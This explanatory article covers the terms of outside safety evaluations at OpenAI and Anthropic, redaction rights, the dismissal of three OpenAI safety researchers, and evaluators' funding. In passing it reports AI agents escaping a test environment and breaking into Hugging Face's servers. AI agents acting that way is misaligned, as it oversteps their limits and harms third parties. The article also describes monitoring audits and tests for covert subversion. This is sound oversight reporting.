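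Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This is a safeguard, because some people with authority over OpenAI will read what the public can't. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, and Transluce has no outside arbitrator if the committee sides with the executives.

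### Six days at OpenAI

These terms developed quickly over the second half of 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders into its offices to study how the agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones, they were two METR staff members and one researcher from another non-profit. The third person worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was under contract to METR, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

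The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have written their report without it. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, and the investigators praised the access it eventually gave them. But investigators can ask for missing records only if they see signs in the existing ones that something is missing.

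The investigators acknowledged other limits to the report. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Mother Jones concluded that the study was "not exactly" complete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the investigators had already admitted that the study was incomplete.

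OpenAI redacted non-public information before publication in late August. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. They also disclosed that the risk of a harsh report discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after their own accidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. No contract clause could have prevented this influence. All of this is the investigators' own account, as reported by The Indian Express, and it is hard to know how much softer the report became as a result.

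METR's rule against taking payment for risk assessments would presumably have ruled out a fee for this investigation.

METR and Redwood also worked at OpenAI the same summer, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood said they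 expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models are aligned. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access too, and within days OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

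At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. It does not explain how evaluators should work, so the companies and evaluators had to agree on that between them.

The private talks went less smoothly than the public statements had suggested. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. One source said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that Reuters' report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved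 the right to approve reports by new firms until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies' fear of leaks seems genuine, since an evaluator's staff could carry what they learn to a competitor. It causes so much trouble because the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, is often the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, whether or not anyone says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

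### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang while it was still negotiating with evaluators. It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information but did not identify the information. Korbak worked on the safety team and had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni and Wang worked on alignment.

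Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts by Korbak and Wang and the company's reply.

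On 8 October the three sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also hear Transluce's complaints. They said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in. They also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

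Both sides could be partly right. A person whose job is to pass information to outsiders can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, and a company that dislikes his warnings may be quicker to punish him for it. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the three researchers can't easily rebut a charge when its details are secret. The dismissals could harm outside assessments even if they were justified. Evaluators learn a good deal from employees who volunteer things that nobody wrote down, and OpenAI's employees may volunteer less after watching METR's main contact leave the building with a security guard.

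### Anthropic's evaluators

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will test models and their safeguards and attack them to find faults. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe models during training, but many details were still unsettled.

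Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or be paid according to their findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so readers of its reports would want to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

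The arrangement with METR came closer to the September pledge. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

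NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier, which METR occupies, combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic's talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, were at an early stage.

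Tiered access lets a company learn whom it can trust with secrets by starting small. But because Anthropic decides who moves up, evaluators on the lower tiers have a reason to behave in ways the company likes. Publishing the conditions for promotion would help, because an evaluator who met them but was not promoted could then complain.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The six work separately from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator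 with legal powers, whereas METR's team is there by invitation.

METR did its other recent work for Anthropic under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed no conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so Anthropic may have seen little worth cutting.

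### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on Monday 16 November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

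Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest.

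METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled the test's scope.

The table compares the four pilots. The Apollo entries combine Apollo's own terms, as thezvi quotes them, with UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. "Not found" means that a term is missing from these public accounts, though the parties may have stated it elsewhere.

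| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, six staff | Not found | Six weeks from early December | Not found |
| Access | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for one large training run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
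| Payment | Not found | Not found; METR says it takes no AI company funding | None; OpenAI covers computing | Not found |
| Staff interviews | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Not found | Researchers OpenAI approves | Not found |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information; details not found | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information; details not found |
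| What may be published | Two reports; statements by employees only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them independently | Findings; details not found | Findings on released models only | Findings and lessons, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In its pilot, Goodfire will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to make improvements. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it offers the public much less of a check than Apollo's pilot does.

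Under Apollo's rule about conversations, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning from its monitoring system, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm an employee's complaint about the company, which could make the employee easier to identify.

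### The right to report one's own limits

Apollo, Transluce and METR all negotiated some right to tell readers how a company's restrictions affected their work. This helps readers identify incomplete reports. Suppose, for example, that outsiders write ten reports on AI companies, and in three of them the company removes something that matters to the conclusions. If the outsiders may not mention redactions, readers have to assume a 30% chance that any one report lacks something important. If the outsiders may mention redactions and always do, readers know which three reports are affected. Companies also have a reason to remove less when readers will be told that something was removed.

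METR used this right at Anthropic shortly before OpenAI announced its pilots. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had access to training and computing data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

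METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had not been allowed to disclose the redactions, readers might have judged the estimate as if it rested only on the remaining evidence.

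The notice can't supply the missing evidence, so other researchers can't check whether METR read the data correctly. METR wrote that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the data, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Some redactions were also hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. Evaluators also have to notice a limit before they can use their right to report it. METR and Redwood could report the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts during the Hugging Face investigation because they had spotted them.

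Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that fully explaining the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR, and he also called the information commercially sensitive. Because both reasons support the same redactions, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. McCandlish added that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, and that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

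METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said it had described every redaction important to that judgement.

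Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but cut nothing from it, whereas it cut most of the best evidence from a report over which it had weaker rights. This is probably because evaluators with deeper access base their conclusions on more confidential information. Anyone who judges an agreement only by its redaction clause could therefore prefer a shallow assessment that readers can check in full to a deep one that they mostly have to trust, even though in this case the deep assessment probably told the public more.

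### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

Critics of the November pilots mostly compare them with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, she said, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews especially valuable because employees "tell you what you're missing". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

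Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had just lost his job at OpenAI and had reason to be angry, but he also knew better than most people what METR had been able to see. Balesni made a similar complaint, which thezvi quotes. In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why this was being negotiated at all after Altman's public commitment. He said nobody had a good answer.

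What the pilots leave out may be a more serious problem than the missing Slack access. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first of the three jobs in Amodei's essay. The second was reporting incidents. thezvi says METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, but its agreed assessment covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The pilots therefore concentrate on the third job, assessing the models, and the public will learn little from them about the conduct of the people who run those models. Nathan Calvin, who also criticised the METR pilot's narrow scope, still considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

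OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce agrees that it will see information outside evaluators generally have not seen, but says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

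The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ. It explains less well why access fell short of the pledge, because Anthropic had given METR something close to employee-like access a month earlier, when the standards were no more settled. OpenAI could argue that it had more reason for caution after dismissing three people over the handling of sensitive information. But Anthropic's other evaluators also have narrower rights than METR, so the two companies' programmes are more alike than their best-known agreements suggest.

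California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents that no evaluator's agreement covers, but lawsuits are slow and the parties often keep such documents sealed.

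## Who pays for independent research

The November agreements set out what OpenAI's four assessors could see, but at least two of them, Transluce and METR, had to fund their salaries from other sources. Donors therefore pay for the weeks these assessors spend examining one of the world's richest start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model and that the problem, "as always, is money".

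Turning down a fee doesn't give an evaluator control of the work. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the AI company sets the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

### The money behind the system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* collected every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matched each one to the organisation responsible and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were done by the companies themselves, or nearly five per card. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

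The same outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and some of them receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments funds these evaluators, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some overlap would occur even by chance. If ten evaluators each took money from one of ten funders picked at random, the probability that they would all have different funders would be 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%.

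Funding can be more concentrated than chance would predict for innocent reasons. Few foundations worry about dangerous AI, and those that do choose among the same few dozen organisations. But if one of these foundations changed its priorities, several evaluators could shrink at once. Readers who see three evaluators agree may also not realise that all three share a funder.

The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so an evaluator that lists its donors looks more tied to companies than one that lists nothing. The real share of evaluators with company money could be higher than the cards suggest. The 68% also depends on how one classifies a test like the virology questions that SecureBio wrote and OpenAI ran. A simple count gives a quick automated benchmark the same weight as the British institute's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards.

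### METR's donors

METR's income has grown quickly, though its published figures are easy to misread. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation, as METR's share of $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. CNBC, citing METR's most recent tax filing, reports total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The Audacious grant alone was larger, so METR must have counted part of it in another year.

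In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. These are promises of money that may arrive over several years. Spread over three years, they would provide about $24 million a year, roughly three-quarters more than the contributions METR received in 2024, whereas CNBC's two figures suggest a fivefold increase. The sum is still large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. In late 2025 METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year (METR, 2025).

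Much of the money is spent on staff. In an earlier appeal, METR explained that it has to hire researchers who might otherwise work for AI companies, where pay had risen steeply. To judge companies' safety arguments, evaluators need to understand how the companies train their models, and the people who understand this best are expensive to hire.

METR said in the same appeal that it would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and would keep such gifts below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by an employee of a leading AI company or at an employee's direction. The second condition closes a loophole, since many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. METR became stricter as it became more prominent, and gave up money it could have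 used.

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports two complaints about METR's independence. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give and has spent heavily on the dangers of AI. Critics include David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration. The complaint about donors is more about their shared worldview than their financial interests. Someone who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated could reasonably worry that these donors would be slow to fund research that reached the same conclusion. But METR's named supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which have funded conservation and public health for decades and have no special attachment to the movement.

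Large grants can make a small organisation's income very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood may have been spending earlier gifts, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, and it spent $2.9 million in 2024. At that rate of spending, the remaining $6.5 million would have lasted little more than two years.

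### Free tokens

METR uses the free tokens it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Several companies have also given it free access to their models when no evaluation was under way.

Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million of donations a year and also uses free tokens from AI companies that would cost $4 million at the listed price. Its accounts show no income from AI companies, but they supply 29% of the resources it uses. The gift may cost the companies much less than it is worth to the evaluator, because the listed price presumably includes a margin above the cost of running the models.

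Some of these tokens are hard to call a gift, because a company that wants a model tested has to let the evaluator use it, and charging for that would be odd. Tokens for research unrelated to the company's request are closer to a donation. Any of the companies could stop supplying them, and METR would then have to buy tokens with donated money or do less research. METR's larger budget makes it less vulnerable to this than it was in 2024. A university group with one small grant would find it harder to replace free credits.

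### Evaluators that accept fees

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, API credits or both, though some decline. It says that it wants the field to have enough money to last and that no payment depends on the result of an assessment.

Apollo Research agrees with OpenAI on fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to resemble established industries in which the people who check a product expect to earn a living from that work. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

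METR's donors bear the cost of its refusal to take fees. If OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for a test, a donor who covers the same work saves OpenAI the money and adds no testing. The donor is paying only for a report that readers are more likely to believe. Whether that is worth $500,000 depends on how much a fee biases an evaluator's judgement and how suspicious readers are. Epoch AI, by contrast, charges AI companies for some work. Epoch AI's *Funders* says that it tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners, and spends any profit on its public research.

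OpenAI's and Apollo's rules against payment by result address only the crudest form of pressure, because a company can still pay in full for an unwelcome report and hire someone else next time. Venkatasubramanian asked whether the business of an auditor who publishes something unfavourable would "dry up". *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that many assessors are small enough to depend heavily on regular contracts from a single company. Specialists in testing the most capable models can't spread this risk across many clients, because only a handful of companies build such models.

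A large firm such as Accenture would easily survive losing Anthropic's evaluation contract, but it also helps to sell the product it evaluates. NPR reports that Accenture already had an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses, and that neither firm's press release on the evaluations acknowledged the possible conflict. Claude would presumably be harder to sell after a strongly negative report on its safety.

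### Venture capital

Vals AI has investors instead of donors, and it has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. Venture capital suits a company that expects to sell to many customers, and Vals tests models on professional tasks that matter to law firms and banks. It suits research on catastrophic risk less well, because few customers will pay to know whether a model might one day escape human control. Apollo divides its funding the same way, using venture money for its monitoring products and philanthropic money for its governance work.

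Investors want the evaluator to have paying customers because that raises the value of their shares. An evaluator that sells both to companies that build models and to companies that buy them has some protection against bias, since it would lose the buyers if its rankings flattered the builders. But a16z, the investor that led Vals's August round, has also put money into OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. Because it has shares in several rivals, it would gain little from a ranking tilted towards one of them and more from a general impression that AI models are ready for professional work.

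### Donors with shares in AI companies

A donor that refuses to fund AI companies can still own part of one. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first funding round, a $124 million deal led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. All three also back large funders of independent AI research. The table shows how they and two other investors with similar ties relate to evaluators discussed here.

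| Source of money | Who provides it | Evaluators supported | Interest in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | METR, Epoch AI | Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | Epoch AI | Moskovitz invested in the same round |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy | METR, Epoch AI | Eric Schmidt invested in the same round and once ran Google |
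| Individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm | Their own money | METR | Jane Street has invested in Anthropic |
| a16z | The fund's investors | Vals AI | The fund has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral |

Epoch AI depends much more on Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, than on the others of these funders. Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. Coefficient has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is roughly 96% of the $50 million in donations with stated amounts. Tallinn gave $600,000 in his own name through a donor-advised fund, in addition to grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list omits smaller gifts and gives no figures for Epoch's commercial work, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower than 96%, but its funding would still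 be hard to replace.

Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. He would no longer gain from them personally, but the non-profit would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

Coefficient's earlier leadership also had personal ties to the companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its published description of the grant that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela and disclosed in later writing that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. He now works at Anthropic. The disclosures were unusually frank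 for a private foundation. They also show that one family had an interest in a major funder of AI safety research and in two of the companies that research examines.

The evaluators' rules mostly don't cover this kind of tie. An Anthropic engineer can't give METR $1,000, but the man who led Anthropic's first funding round can support it through the fund he finances. Apollo's published policy covers money from the organisations it evaluates and the holdings of its own staff, but doesn't mention investors or donors who own shares in those organisations. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. NPR quotes METR describing its policy as a balance between "required skills and potential bias", which leaves room for judgement.

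Koivula and Tlaie note that an evaluator's own employees may also be shareholders. People who leave an AI company often keep shares they can't sell for some time, which gives them a personal reason to hope the company does well. Asking them to sell wouldn't help, so Apollo's rule of removing them from the evaluation is probably the best available, though it leaves an already small team without the person who knows the company best.

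A donor's shares in an AI company don't show what the donor wants. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A pause would hardly have helped Anthropic's early investors. Donors like him may hold shares to influence a company, or because they intend to give the proceeds away. But a reader who knew only that METR and Epoch get most of their money from charitable sources would not guess how many of those sources began with an investment in Anthropic.

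Epoch also has a direct financial stake in AI, because it invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would increase its capacity when its work matters most. This is a sound way to manage a charity's reserves. But Epoch's published estimates of AI progress can influence investors, although the effect of any one estimate on a diversified portfolio is presumably tiny.

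AI company staff may soon outspend all these donors. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. If even a small part of this money went to AI safety, it would exceed everything in Epoch's list many times over. METR's published rule bars it from accepting such gifts from current employees, but doesn't mention former employees, who may hold just as many shares.

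### Companies as grant-makers

AI companies also fund outside research other than pre-release product testing. Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. Grantees also get access to Anthropic's models and technical help, and they are to "work fully independently". Companies and universities had both neglected the subject, so the grants could pay for research that would otherwise not exist.

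Anthropic still chose the subject and the form of the results. It wants tests that anyone can run on a model, published as open-source projects. Such tests are useful to every developer, and publishing them makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad score. They are less suited to studying how chatbots affect people over time, so a psychologist who wanted to follow 500 heavy users for a year might have to find another funder.

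Philanthropic funders also choose research subjects. Open Philanthropy published a call for proposals on testing what AI models can do, arguing that such tests were not on track for the role people expected them to play and that outside evaluators already had too little access. Unlike an AI company, a foundation that asks for better tests of dangerous abilities has no product whose reputation the results could harm, though its founders' shares could count as a commercial interest.

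Much company money goes to research on the economy. Anthropic partnered with the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, to study how AI affects work and broaden the methods for studying this. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a $200 million donation to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, starting with funding for studies, according to Fortune (2026). DeVaan, an academic who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, objected that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants governments to do their own research on the benefits and harms of AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

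DeVaan's objection applies most strongly to subjects in which the company has a political interest, such as the cost of unemployment caused by AI. Economists at Chicago have tenure and reputations that don't depend on Anthropic. But they may need its usage data to answer policymakers' questions, and Anthropic can decide which data to share.

Anthropic's fellows programme, which began at the end of 2024, gives people a stipend and a computing budget to do safety research for several months. Fellows are not employees, but Anthropic staff supervise them. The programme trains people who would otherwise find it hard to enter the field, and fellows publish much of their work. Good fellows can also hope for a job at Anthropic afterwards, which gives them a strong reason to choose projects that Anthropic's researchers like.

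Some of this giving will depend on the companies' value. Anthropic has committed a portion of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose stake is designed to increase as the company grows. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, and in October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Organisations that rely on grants from such funds would have more money when the companies do well, even if a strict rule barred the funds from ever interfering in research.

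### Government money

Governments pay for independent research mainly through grants, contracts and their own institutes. METR, for instance, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch has advised the same office and the British science department. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among its backers, so public grants can contain some company money.

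Government contracts have an advantage over company fees because the customer wants to know about risks and doesn't sell a model. But they can be less open than private grants. Epoch prefers projects whose results it can publish, and its example of an exception is advising governments on sensitive topics. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one government would also have reason to study what that government cares about.

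Government funding is still small compared with philanthropic funding. METR calls its European contract a small part of its income, and Coefficient gave Epoch more in October 2026 than the Alignment Project had to distribute when it began. Venkatasubramanian's business model for independent evaluation doesn't yet exist in government either, so most evaluators still have to choose between fees and donations.

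### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows how a funder can gain something more useful than a favourable report. The benchmark, published in November 2024, consisted of hundreds of original mathematics problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians and kept private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The best models then solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation.

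Earlier versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI, and many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying. After a contributor's complaint circulated online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that it should have been more open. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

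Epoch set out the terms on 23 January in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had no way to check, and OpenAI had presented the score as a sign of o3's mathematical ability when it announced the model. Even without training on the answers, a company that can read the problems knows what kinds of mathematics to train its model on. OpenAI's competitors didn't have that advantage. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for more money, if they had known.

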